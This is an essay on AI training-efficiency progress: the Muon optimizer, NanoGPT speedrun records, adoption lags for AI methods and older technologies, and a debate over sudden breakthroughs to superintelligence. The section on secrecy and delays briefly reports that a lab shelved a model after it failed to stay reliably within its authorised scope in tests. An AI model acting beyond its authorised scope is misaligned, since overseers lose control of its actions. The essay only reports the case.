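Muon updates each weight matrix as a whole. It keeps one running average of the gradients, the momentum matrix *M*. *M* acts more strongly in some directions than in others, and its singular values measure those strengths. If a few are much larger than the rest, an update that used *M* directly would change the network almost entirely in those few directions. Muon keeps the directions but brings all the singular values close to 1, which makes the update approximately orthogonal.

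Calculating the singular values exactly would take too long. Muon instead shrinks *M* until none of them exceeds 1, calls the result *X*, and applies this formula five times:

*X* ← 3.4445*X* − 4.7750(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + 2.0315(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*

Each pass turns a singular value *x* into 3.4445*x* − 4.7750*x*³ + 2.0315*x*⁵. Over five passes, a value of 0.1 becomes 0.34, 0.99, 0.71, 1.11 and finally 0.71. A value of 0.01 ends at 0.70, so a direction that started ten times weaker gets almost the same weight. The formula needs only matrix multiplications, which graphics processors do quickly. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, puts the extra training time below 2%.

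### The NanoGPT speedrun

Keller Jordan, who led Muon's development, also runs the contest where it first succeeded. Contestants train a language model to a loss of 3.28 on FineWeb, a collection of web text, as fast as they can on eight Nvidia H100 chips. The starting point was Andrej Karpathy's copy of the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters and took 45 minutes to reach that loss. Contestants can change almost anything except the text, and they must submit enough runs to show that they didn't reach the target by luck. They publish their code, so the next contestant can start from the current record.

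| Date | Change | Minutes | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | Karpathy's baseline | 45 | – |
| 6 June | Tuned learning rate, rotary position signals | 31.4 | 1.43 |
| 4 October | Muon | 24.9 | 1.26 |
| 11 October | Improvements to Muon | 22.3 | 1.12 |
| 14 October | Four changes, including normalised queries and keys | 15.2 | 1.47 |
| 18 October | Muon's extra work divided among the chips | 13.1 | 1.16 |
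| 18 October | Newer version of PyTorch, the training software | 12.0 | 1.09 |
| 3 November | Separate input and output embeddings | 10.8 | 1.11 |
| 6 November | Extra skip connections and other changes | 8.2 | 1.32 |
| 8 November | 16-bit activations | 7.8 | 1.05 |
| 10 November | More skip connections, doubled learning rate | 7.2 | 1.08 |
| 19 November | Faster attention software, longer context | 5.03 | 1.43 |
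| By 26 January 2025 | Nine further records | 2.93 | 1.7 in all |
| By March 2026 | 56 further records | 1.43 | 2.1 in all |

The last speed-up allows for a change in the timing rules, which raised the January 2025 time to 3.00 minutes.

A change enters the record as soon as somebody submits it, so there is no adoption lag and progress comes in sudden steps. The record time did not change for four months before Muon, then fell from 31.4 minutes to 5.03 in under seven weeks. Muon itself made training 1.6 times as fast, in three steps over two weeks.

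Much of the early speedup came from ideas that already existed. METR (2026) classified all 77 records up to March 2026 and found that Muon was the only invention among the first 20. The rest imported or adapted known methods, much as CPLEX's developers did when they finally built decades of theory into their solver. Over the whole period, imported ideas made training 6.7 times as fast, adapted ones 3.0 times and new inventions 1.6 times.

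Later progress came in smaller steps. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists sixteen changes behind that drop, each estimated to save between half a second and four seconds. From January 2025 to March 2026, the record improved about 1.9-fold a year. This is close to the long-term rate in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, which estimates that the compute needed to train a GPT-2-sized model has fallen 1.6-fold a year since 2019.

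So a curve can look fairly smooth without any lag, because there are many inventions and none is very large. But the contest's design made any other result very unlikely, because it starts from a transformer and holds the model's size roughly fixed. This excludes both the switch from LSTMs and any gain from making models bigger.

### What had to change for larger models

Liu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*, applied Muon to much larger models at Moonshot AI. They found that its advantage faded as they trained bigger models on more text. Some weights kept growing until they were too large for the 16-bit number format to store precisely. Jordan's version had no weight decay, so they added the form used in AdamW. In a test with 800 million parameters and 100 billion tokens, the original Muon reduced the loss faster at first, but the version with weight decay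 ended with a lower loss than both the original and AdamW.

Another problem was that Muon's updates have smaller entries for larger matrices. An orthogonal matrix with *A* rows and *B* columns has min(*A*, *B*) singular values of 1, so its squared entries add up to min(*A*, *B*). It has *AB* entries, so the average squared entry is 1/max(*A*, *B*), and the typical entry is the square root of that. The typical entry is 0.031 for a matrix whose longer side is 1,024 and 0.0078 for one whose longer side is 16,384, so the larger matrix would learn four times more slowly. Liu and colleagues multiply each update by 0.2√max(*A*, *B*), which makes the typical entry 0.2 for a matrix of any shape. AdamW's updates are usually between 0.2 and 0.4, so developers can keep the learning rate and weight decay they had already tuned for AdamW.

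Muon also didn't fit the usual software for large clusters. AdamW can update each weight separately, so developers can spread one matrix's gradients over many chips, but Muon needs the whole matrix to calculate an update. Liu and colleagues wrote a version that gathers the pieces, calculates the full update and keeps only the part each chip needs. NVIDIA later offered an alternative that assigns whole layers to different chips.

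With these changes, Moonshot trained Moonlight, a mixture-of-experts model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight uses about 3 billion parameters for each token, so its training took roughly 10²³ FLOP. That is about 50,000 times the compute of an October 2024 speedrun entry, which trained on 2.67 billion tokens. Moonshot published the paper on 24 February 2025, less than five months after Muon's first record.

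Kimi K2 exposed another weakness of Muon, which is that the scores attention calculates from queries and keys can grow until training becomes unstable. Moonshot added QK-Clip, which scales down the query and key weights when the scores get too large. The problem may not have appeared in the speedrun because contestants started normalising queries and keys, which limits the scores, ten days after Muon arrived.

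### Which later models use Muon

METR names GLM-4.5, another Chinese model from July 2025, as a second early user. DeepSeek-V4 is the clearest documented case among the leading models of 2026. Its model card and paper, *Towards Highly Efficient Million-Token Context Intelligence* (2026), both name Muon as the optimizer. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion for each token and was trained on more than 32 trillion tokens. That comes to about 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP of training compute, nearly three times as much as DeepSeek-V3 used.

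DeepSeek modified Muon further. According to *DeepSeek V4 Arch Train* (2026), a technical summary, V4 applies the orthogonalising formula ten times instead of five, with gentler coefficients in the last two passes to bring the singular values closer to 1. It doesn't need QK-Clip and still uses AdamW for the embeddings, the output layer and normalisation. *MeqMuon* (2026) reports that DeepSeek set the typical update size to 0.18, compared with 0.2 for Moonlight and Kimi K2.

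Moonshot's later Kimi models probably use Muon too, given how much the company has invested in it. The adoption lag was between five and nine months, depending on whether Moonlight counts as a leading model. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic generally keep their choice of optimizer secret, and their largest training runs probably take more compute than DeepSeek's, so nobody outside these companies can say whether the scale-up lag has ended.

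The development lag depends on the starting date. Jordan traces the orthogonalising step to a 2024 paper by Jeremy Bernstein and Laker Newhouse, who sent him a draft. Counting from that paper, the lag would be a matter of months at most. But their work builds on Shampoo, a 2018 optimizer, and other researchers had orthogonalised gradients by slower methods as early as 2015.

### How large is the gain?

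Liu and colleagues report that Muon matches AdamW's performance with about 52% of the training compute, roughly a twofold gain in efficiency. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, found a much smaller gain. They argue that many new optimizers look good because researchers compare them with a badly tuned AdamW. In one widely copied recipe, changing only AdamW's learning rate made training a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast, as large a gain as researchers claim for most new optimizers.

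To make the comparison fair, the researchers tuned each of eleven optimizers separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept any change that clearly lowered the loss, and repeated this until no change helped. They did this at several model sizes and amounts of text, then used the results to predict good settings for a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They measured the gain as the number of tokens AdamW would need to reach the same loss, divided by the number the new optimizer used.

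No optimizer had a gain above 1.4. Muon and its closest rivals reached 1.3 to 1.4 on the smallest models but only about 1.1 at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon no longer improved scores on other benchmarks. A curve fitted to 16 runs predicts that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. Counting tokens also leaves out the extra time Muon takes per step. Wen and colleagues put this at under 10% with good software, but an increase close to 10% would cancel a gain of 1.1.

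Wen and colleagues criticise Liu and colleagues for using the same settings for Muon and AdamW and for comparing models before training had finished. But sharing settings needn't favour Muon. If Moonshot had tuned them for AdamW, the comparison would more likely understate Muon's gain. Comparing models before training ends is a more serious weakness, because which optimizer is ahead can change as the learning rate falls.

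The contest results also suggest that gains shrink somewhat with size. Jordan scaled the code of 18 October 2024 up to 1.5 billion parameters and matched the GPT-2 of that size on one benchmark for $233. Karpathy's version cost $576, about 2.5 times as much. On the small model, the same day's records were 3.4 and 3.8 times as fast as the original. The comparison covers all the changes up to that date, so it is weak evidence about Muon alone, and Jordan expects some of the contest's tricks not to scale.

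DeepSeek's choice of Muon counts against the prediction that it performs worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. A company probably wouldn't use a worse optimizer in such an expensive run, although DeepSeek may have valued stability as much as speed. Wen and colleagues tested nothing above 1.2 billion parameters, but they found that Muon's gain rises with the amount of training text, and DeepSeek had plenty. A gain between 1.1 and 2 seems likely for large models, but no independent group has measured it at that size.

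### A gain that shrinks with scale

Scaling a model from 130 million to 1.2 billion parameters, with the training text growing in proportion, takes about 85 times as much compute. If the gain falls from 1.4 to 1.1 over that range, it shrinks by about 12% with every tenfold increase in compute. If compute grows 4.1-fold a year, the decline takes just over three years. A gain that grew 1.6-fold a year, like the transformer's, would more than quadruple in that time.

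The two kinds of method therefore affect a trend in opposite ways. If a method's gain shrinks with scale, efficiency jumps when developers adopt it and then rises a little more slowly than it otherwise would, because each larger run gains less from the method. This loss can't exceed the original jump, since developers can always go back to AdamW. The decline never appears when the target is fixed, as in the speedrun, and measurements on small models will overstate what large developers gain.

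The jump would be hard to see in any case. At the rate Ho and colleagues estimate, a twofold gain equals about eight months of ordinary progress, and a 1.1-fold gain equals just over one month.

### Why the lag was short

Muon's first record took 24.9 minutes on eight chips. Repeating the run would cost about $11 at $3.44 per chip-hour, the 2024 price in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*. Contestants also had a reason to check the result, because anyone who could tune AdamW to do as well would have set a record by switching back. Moonshot could start from public code and a result that contestants had tried to beat for months.

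Muon was also easy to adopt. It leaves the finished model's design unchanged, so developers don't need new software to run the model, and Moonshot published its Muon code for large clusters. PyTorch now includes Muon and offers both Jordan's and Moonshot's rules for setting the size of updates.

Because the test is so cheap, AI agents can also take part. METR counts four records with an agent as co-contributor, all fairly shallow improvements. Wang (2026) reports that AI-driven work by the company Recursive cut the record from 79.7 to 77.34 seconds in June 2026. Prime Intellect found that agents were good at searching through settings and combining methods but depended on people's records for new ideas.

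A test that takes little compute can only speed up the adoption of methods that already work on small models. Muon is also a rare success among optimizers. Wen and colleagues list at least six others whose inventors claimed to at least double training speed, but as of 2025 they knew of only one notable large model, Kimi K2, that had moved away from AdamW.

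## Are the lags getting shorter, and would the next breakthrough be gradual?

Muon reached a trillion-parameter model nine months after its first record, and reasoning training spread in about five months, whereas mixture-of-experts, the older method, took almost seven years. These cases suggest that lags are shrinking, but three methods are a very small sample, and OpenAI took up the transformer within a year as early as 2018. A longer list of inventions should be a better guide.

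### What a list of successful methods can't show

Barnett compiled such a list, with dates for 36 pretraining innovations that Meta used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek used in DeepSeek-V3. The table below shows the years from sixteen of these innovations to the publication of the Llama 3 paper (23 July 2024) and the DeepSeek-V3 paper (27 December 2024). A dash means that Barnett doesn't list the innovation for that model.

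| Innovation | Date | Years to Llama 3 | Years to DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding (splits rare words into fragments) | August 2015 | 8.9 | 9.3 |
| Transformer | June 2017 | 7.1 | 7.5 |
| AdamW | November 2017 | 6.7 | 7.1 |
| ZeRO | October 2019 | 4.8 | 5.2 |
| RMSNorm | October 2019 | 4.8 | – |
| SwiGLU | February 2020 | 4.4 | – |
| Rotary position signals | February 2021 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
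| Chinchilla rule | March 2022 | 2.3 | – |
| FlashAttention | May 2022 | 2.2 | – |
| 8-bit number formats | June 2022 | – | 2.6 |
| Grouped-query attention | May 2023 | 1.2 | – |
| 8-bit training of language models | October 2023 | – | 1.2 |
| DeepSeek's design with many small experts | January 2024 | – | 1.0 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | April 2024 | – | 0.7 |
| Ending training on high-quality data | May 2024 | 0.2 | – |
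| Load balancing without an extra loss term | August 2024 | – | 0.3 |

Over the full list, the median is 3.4 years for the 24 innovations in Llama 3 and 2.4 years for the 17 in DeepSeek-V3.

The lags get steadily shorter down the table because of how they are calculated. Each one is the model's date minus the innovation's date, so an innovation that came a year later has a lag exactly one year shorter. Lags calculated this way for the parts in a 1990 car would also be shorter for the later inventions.

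These aren't adoption lags either. Meta used grouped-query attention in Llama 2, two months after the paper appeared, so the 1.2 years is mostly the time between Llama 2 and Llama 3. The difference between the two medians also doesn't mean much. DeepSeek invented five of its seventeen innovations itself, all within the year before V3, and Barnett warns that developers tend to cite their own work. Without those five, DeepSeek's median is 3.2 years, close to Meta's.

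The list also leaves out every idea that failed or has not yet been widely adopted. If a method from 2019 becomes standard in 2029, the list will include its ten-year lag only then.

Recording when a developer first used each method would not solve this. Suppose researchers publish seven useful methods every year, and developers adopt one after one year, another after two years, and so on up to seven. A list compiled at the end of 2024 would include all seven methods from 2017, with an average lag of 4 years, but only two from 2022, with an average lag of 1.5 years. Lags would seem to have fallen by more than half, even though the true average was 4 years throughout.

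A fair test would start from the inventions instead of the successful models. It would take every method from a given year that met some standard, such as a gain that a second group had reproduced, and measure the share that reached another developer's leading model within a fixed period, such as two years. In the example, this share is two out of seven for both 2017 and 2022, so the test correctly finds no change. Without the standard, an increase in weak papers would lower the share even if developers adopted good methods faster. The test would also need the same kind of starting date for every method, and records from the companies that keep their designs secret.

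### Two centuries of older technologies

Economists have better records for older inventions. Comin and Hobijn (2008), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, studied 15 technologies in 166 countries, from steamships and railways to the internet. They inferred when each country adopted a technology from the shape of its usage curve. On a logarithmic scale, use rises steeply at first and then flattens, so a country whose curve is still steep probably started late. They estimate that the United States adopted merchant steamships in 1813, 25 years after the first American steamboat patent, and that Nigeria adopted them in 1959.

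The method gave plausible and precise estimates for 836 of 1,278 combinations of country and technology. The average adoption lag is 47 years in the 2008 draft and 45 in the version published in 2010. Half of the countries took about a century to adopt steamships and railways, but under 15 years to adopt personal computers and the internet. On average, countries adopted a technology 4.3 years faster if it was invented ten years later. The trend was almost the same before and after 1950, so computers can't have started it.

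Some of this decline has the same cause as the pattern in the table of AI methods. The data end in 2003, when the internet was 20 years old by the economists' dating, so no country could have a lag longer than 20 years for it. This cutoff can't explain the decline among technologies from before 1950, which all had at least half a century to spread. However, the economists studied only technologies that succeeded.

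Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, in *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, extended the work to 31 technologies and found an average lag of 41 years. They report in their summary that the lag fell from 50 years for technologies invented before 1950 to 15 years for those invented after 2000. The 15-year figure is puzzling because the only inventions in their results from after 2000 are 3G and 4G mobile networks, with average lags of 7 and 2 years.

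Some recent technologies spread slowly. Solar cells and kidney transplants both date from 1954 in this dataset, but the average lag was 56 years for solar cells and 14 for transplants. Electric cars took 37 years counting from a 1973 General Motors prototype, and would have taken more than a century counting from the first electric cars. Fink and colleagues suggest that infrastructure, ease of scaling up and government policy may explain why some green technologies spread faster than others. 4G had the advantage of being introduced in countries that already had mobile networks, much as reasoning training was introduced in labs that already had pretrained models.

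Lags between countries are only a loose guide to lags between AI labs. In an earlier version of their study, Comin and Hobijn (2006) attributed adoption lags largely to low levels of education and little openness to trade. Those factors can't explain lags between leading labs, whose researchers come from the same universities and read the same papers. The historical record therefore makes shorter lags in AI plausible, but we can't tell from it how fast they should shrink. Comin and Hobijn also point out that the trend they found can't continue forever.

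### What could shorten the lags

AI systems now do much of the programming in AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that its model Claude wrote over 80% of the code the company merged in May 2026, up from low single digits before February 2025. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic used its own models' ratings to estimate that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. Yet Anthropic has found no sustained doubling in the pace of its progress.

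These findings are compatible. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). To double the speed, AI would have to cut the total time in half. Researchers may spend much of that time waiting for experiments to finish, and faster programming doesn't shorten the wait.

AI-written code should shorten tooling lag the most. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes describes how labs have to redo their engineering whenever they expand. A company that uses 60% of its chips' capacity may fall to 40% when it buys more, because the chips spend longer waiting for each other, and its engineers must find new tricks to get back to 60%. If AI agents can do this work in weeks instead of months, methods that depend on new software will be delayed less. Agents can also run many small experiments without supervision.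 This helps most with finding good settings, as in the NanoGPT contest, where agents still relied on people for new ideas.

Open models give every developer something to copy. Recent estimates put the best of them about four months behind the best closed models. This performance gap doesn't measure the adoption lag, because an open developer may catch up by different means, such as training on a closed model's answers, without learning how the closed model works.

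### What could lengthen or hide them

Experiments are getting more expensive. According to Barnett, the compute that researchers used to develop an innovation grew about 2.5-fold a year, excluding the quarter of innovations that needed almost none. The published experiments on predicting several tokens at once took nearly 10,000 times as much compute as those on the original transformer. Compute per dollar grew only about 1.3-fold a year, so the cost of the experiments roughly doubled every year.

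That is a serious obstacle for universities but less of one for large labs, whose biggest training runs grew about fourfold a year. Barnett expects that if the trend continues, the typical innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP to develop in 2028, which is still 10 to 100 times less than the largest models of 2025 took to train.

However, his estimates leave out failed attempts and often the later runs that confirm a method works at scale. Developers can't safely skip the confirmation runs. Forethought cites *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which claims that filtering the training text helps at low compute, but that not filtering is best with enough compute. A lab that relied on its small experiments would therefore make the wrong choice for its largest model.

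Construction also limits how short the lags can get. If a method needs ten times as much compute as any lab has, and the largest compute budgets grow 4.1-fold a year, the wait is about 1.6 years. AI-written code can't shorten that wait by much, since someone still has to build the data centres and make the chips.

Secrecy lengthens adoption lags and makes them look shorter than they are. When a company doesn't publish a method, its rivals have to rediscover it, but outsiders can only measure the lag from the day they first see a result. If a lab uses a method privately for a year and a rival matches it three months after the first lab releases its result, the lag looks like three months when it was fifteen. Barnett can't correct for this, because his list covers only two open models.

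In 2026 companies also held models back on safety grounds. OpenAI dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during tests, according to Reuters (September 2026) in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. Google announced Gemini 4 Argon with restricted initial access that September, according to Business Today (October 2026) in *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks*. A lab may keep improving its methods while its public models stay the same. When it next releases a model, several months of gradual progress can appear on a chart in one day.

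There is good evidence of short lags only for methods that developers can test cheaply and add to their existing systems. There is no comparable evidence that ideas become working versions faster than they used to, or that developers now adopt new methods sooner in the largest training runs.

### Why the next breakthrough might be gradual

Even if labs copy each other within weeks, a breakthrough could still look gradual. The argument for this has three premises.

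A new method starts out weak because its inventors haven't found the best settings or fixed its faults, while the established method has had years of refinement. Diffusion models took five years to catch up with GANs on small images, and when they did, the best score improved only slightly.

It also needs new tools. Developers get these working at different times, as they did with mixture-of-experts models, which spreads the gain out.

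Finally, the method needs compute that nobody has built yet. Its gain then can't grow faster than training budgets, as with the transformer's advantage over the LSTM.

The premises don't hold for every method. Reasoning training needed little extra compute and arrived as a visible step.

### Byrnes's case for a sudden breakthrough

Byrnes expects all three premises to fail for the most important breakthrough. In *Foom & Doom 1*, he argues that language models will never reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which he means AI that could, for example, found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in yearly revenue without human help. He expects AGI to come from a different, more brain-like learning algorithm and to lead quickly to superintelligence, which would figure things out much better and faster than people in essentially every field.

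Byrnes's main evidence that such an algorithm exists is the human brain. Its design has to be simple enough to fit in the genome, and it changed little after our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees, yet it enabled humans to invent farming, science and rockets. Nobody knows how the cortex, the brain's outer layer, does this. Byrnes infers that researchers have missed something important and fairly simple.

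He agrees that the new method will be weak for a long time, but he thinks hardly anyone will notice. Language models can already do so much that a rival method will attract little money or attention until it can do something they can't. By then, he thinks, the hard part will be over, and perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research will separate the method from superintelligence. *AI 2027*, a scenario by other researchers, puts the same gap at millions of person-years.

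He expects such a short gap because language models got useful abilities early by imitating human text, whereas a brain-like system would have to learn from scratch. He compares it to AlphaZero, a program that learned board games by playing against itself. Getting such a program to the level of a skilled player takes a lot of work, but making it far better than any human takes little more.

Byrnes argues that tools wouldn't cause much delay either. Researchers would speed up the algorithm and run it across many chips while it still looked unimportant, because nobody would wait a year for a training run if a few months of programming could shorten it to weeks. If they got stuck, they could consult 100,000 existing papers on how the brain works.

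His most radical guess is that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a system to human level, with a thousandth of the compute that developers used for language models in 2022. He bases this on his views about what the brain calculates, which he defends elsewhere.

Together, these guesses leave at most two years between the method seeming irrelevant and superintelligence. Byrnes doesn't rule out that a single training run could go all the way from one to the other. None of this requires AI to improve itself. An efficiency chart would show no effect from the method for years, then a gain of at least a thousandfold.

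Byrnes concedes that sudden breakthroughs of this kind are rare in technologies with large potential profits, because someone has usually found the idea already. His counterexamples, which include wheels on suitcases and Bitcoin, show that people can overlook a simple idea for years, but suitcase design didn't attract billions of dollars a year in spending, as AI does. His comparison with the Riemann Hypothesis, an unsolved problem in mathematics with a million-dollar prize, is better, because many able people have failed to prove it and the proof may still be short.

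His case is weakest where he uses the brain to support his estimate of 0 to 30 person-years. The brain shows that a better algorithm is possible, but researchers could still need decades to get from a crude version to a good one.

### Greenblatt's reply

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, replied in the comments on the essay that he expects researchers to find a weaker version of any new method first and combine it with language models, so that its early gains become part of the existing trend. The trend might steepen, but it wouldn't have to jump. His argument doesn't depend on language models reaching superintelligence by themselves.

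He thinks a simple idea can take a long time to perfect. He says a 30-page guide could explain the core of modern language models, yet the models took many years of research.

Byrnes had challenged anyone who expects slow progress to name the bottleneck that would cause it. Greenblatt names efficiency. The first useful version of the next breakthrough might need a thousand times as much compute as a human brain uses in a lifetime, and researchers would take a while to close that gap. Labs wouldn't wait, because they could run the inefficient version on a huge cluster. He therefore expects a system that automates large parts of AI research to arrive more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

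Greenblatt also reads the history of board games differently. Chess and Go programs took many years to pass through the range of human ability. He estimates that ten times the compute improved AlphaZero by about 2 to 4 standard deviations of skill among human Go players. Going from skilled play, 2 standard deviations above the human median, to strongly superhuman play, at 7.5, would then take 30 to 300 times as much compute.

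A lab that had to reach that much compute by growing 4.1-fold a year would need between 2.4 and 4 years, but a lab that already had it might need only one long run. The estimate can therefore support either side, and Greenblatt accepts that data centres built for language models would speed up progress. But he expects smaller gains in practice, about 1.2 standard deviations for every tenfold increase in compute when AI is near the level of the best humans. At that rate, the same improvement would take nearly 40,000 times as much compute, which no lab is likely to have spare.

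Byrnes doubts that adding imitation to the new method would help. He argues that someone who hears a remark they don't understand asks what it means, and that a reflex to repeat it instead would interfere with learning. He compares language models to the Go programs that came before DeepMind's AlphaGo, and the new method to AlphaGo and its successors. Greenblatt points out that this comparison weakens Byrnes's case, because it implies that language models would already do a large share of human work, and that the new method would then overtake the best people over a year or two with vast computing resources.

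Another commenter supports Greenblatt by arguing that evolution works in small steps that each have to be useful, so the brain's algorithm should consist of many improvements, perhaps twenty, and researchers might need a long time to find each one. A third commenter answers that researchers may not find the improvements in the order evolution did. Engineers who copy a modern steam engine piece by piece may have nothing that works until they add the last piece, even though the original inventors had a working machine at every stage.

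In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes argues that if most of the efficiency gain came from the transformer, developers must have come close to the limit of their method fairly soon, without a long series of further discoveries. He calls this weak evidence and says he hasn't checked whether image classification followed a different pattern. It probably did, since Hernandez and Brown found five separate steps between 2012 and 2019, none of which dominates the total.

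The dispute depends mostly on whether an unfinished version of the next method would be useful enough for labs to build on. Greenblatt's view seems more likely, because labs with billions of dollars to spend have strong reasons to use anything that improves their models even slightly. But his argument doesn't cover a method that brings no benefit until it is nearly complete, and nobody can rule out such a method in advance.

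### If the discovery comes late

A jump is more likely now than in 2017 because there is already enough compute that a newly discovered method could bring its whole gain in one large run. Forethought imagines groups of useful methods becoming available one after another as training runs grow, so some may go undiscovered while their potential gain increases.

The transformer's curve gives a rough idea of how large the efficiency gain could be. Suppose a new method only matches its rival at 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, the compute used for the big transformer of 2017, and its efficiency advantage grows in proportion to compute to the power 0.35. At 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the size of today's largest runs by Forethought's figures, the new method would be about 210 times as efficient as its rival.

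Even a test at 10²² FLOP, a ten-thousandth of the largest budget, would show a gain of about 8. A large jump from this source therefore requires an idea that nobody has thought of or gotten to work.

### Jumps in other technologies

Large jumps in technology do happen. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) reports how the research group AI Impacts looked for them in 37 technological trends. The researchers extended each trend forward and calculated how many years of progress at the earlier rate each new record represented. Ten events clearly represented more than 100 years of progress, and another five represented between ten and 100. In 48 other cases, progress departed from the best-guess trend by at least ten years, but the earlier trend was too unclear for the researchers to conclude much.

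The ten events are the Pyramid of Djoser, the steamship Great Eastern, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, the George Washington Bridge, nuclear weapons, the Paris Gun of the First World War, intercontinental missiles and a superconductor made of yttrium, barium, copper and oxygen. Over about a thousand years, conventional explosives went from half as powerful as TNT, weight for weight, to twice as powerful. The first nuclear weapons were about 4,500 times as powerful as TNT.

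The transatlantic flight shows how gradual improvement can produce a jump. Aeroplanes got faster and flew further every year after 1903, but they couldn't beat the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could fly about 1,600 miles nonstop. Alcock and Brown did this in 1919, at an average speed about four times that of the fastest liners. Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first aeroplane could have crossed the ocean, it would have been only about six years ahead of the trend for ships.

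This is close to what Byrnes expects for brain-like AI, where years of progress make no difference until the method passes a threshold. Training efficiency has no such threshold if researchers measure it by loss, since any improvement lowers the loss a little. Tests of whole tasks do have one, because a model that gets nine steps out of ten right may still fail every time. Sudden jumps are therefore more likely in what AI systems can do than in how efficiently developers train them.

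In 1986 researchers discovered a related superconductor that worked at about 30 kelvin, which surprised theorists but was not far above the trend. The yttrium compound, which worked above 90 kelvin, followed in 1987. The weak first version came before the largest jump, as Greenblatt would expect, but only by a year.

The size of a jump also depends on the trend researchers compare it with. The Great Eastern was about 400 years ahead of trend if ships were growing steadily. But warships of the period had been growing faster and faster, and if that pattern applied to all ships, the Great Eastern was only 11 to 13 years ahead. The choice of measure matters too. The first transatlantic cable took 16 hours to send 98 words. That was far faster than a ship for a short message, but slower for anything longer than about 1,400 words.

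We can't estimate how likely a jump is in AI from ten events in 37 trends. AI Impacts was looking for discontinuities, so the trends aren't a random sample, and Grace warns that much of the data is unreliable. Several of the jumps also came from unusual spending or ambition. For example, Germany built the Paris Gun to frighten Parisians, and it was not very effective as a weapon. The researchers found no robust discontinuity for AlexNet, the most famous breakthrough in image classification.
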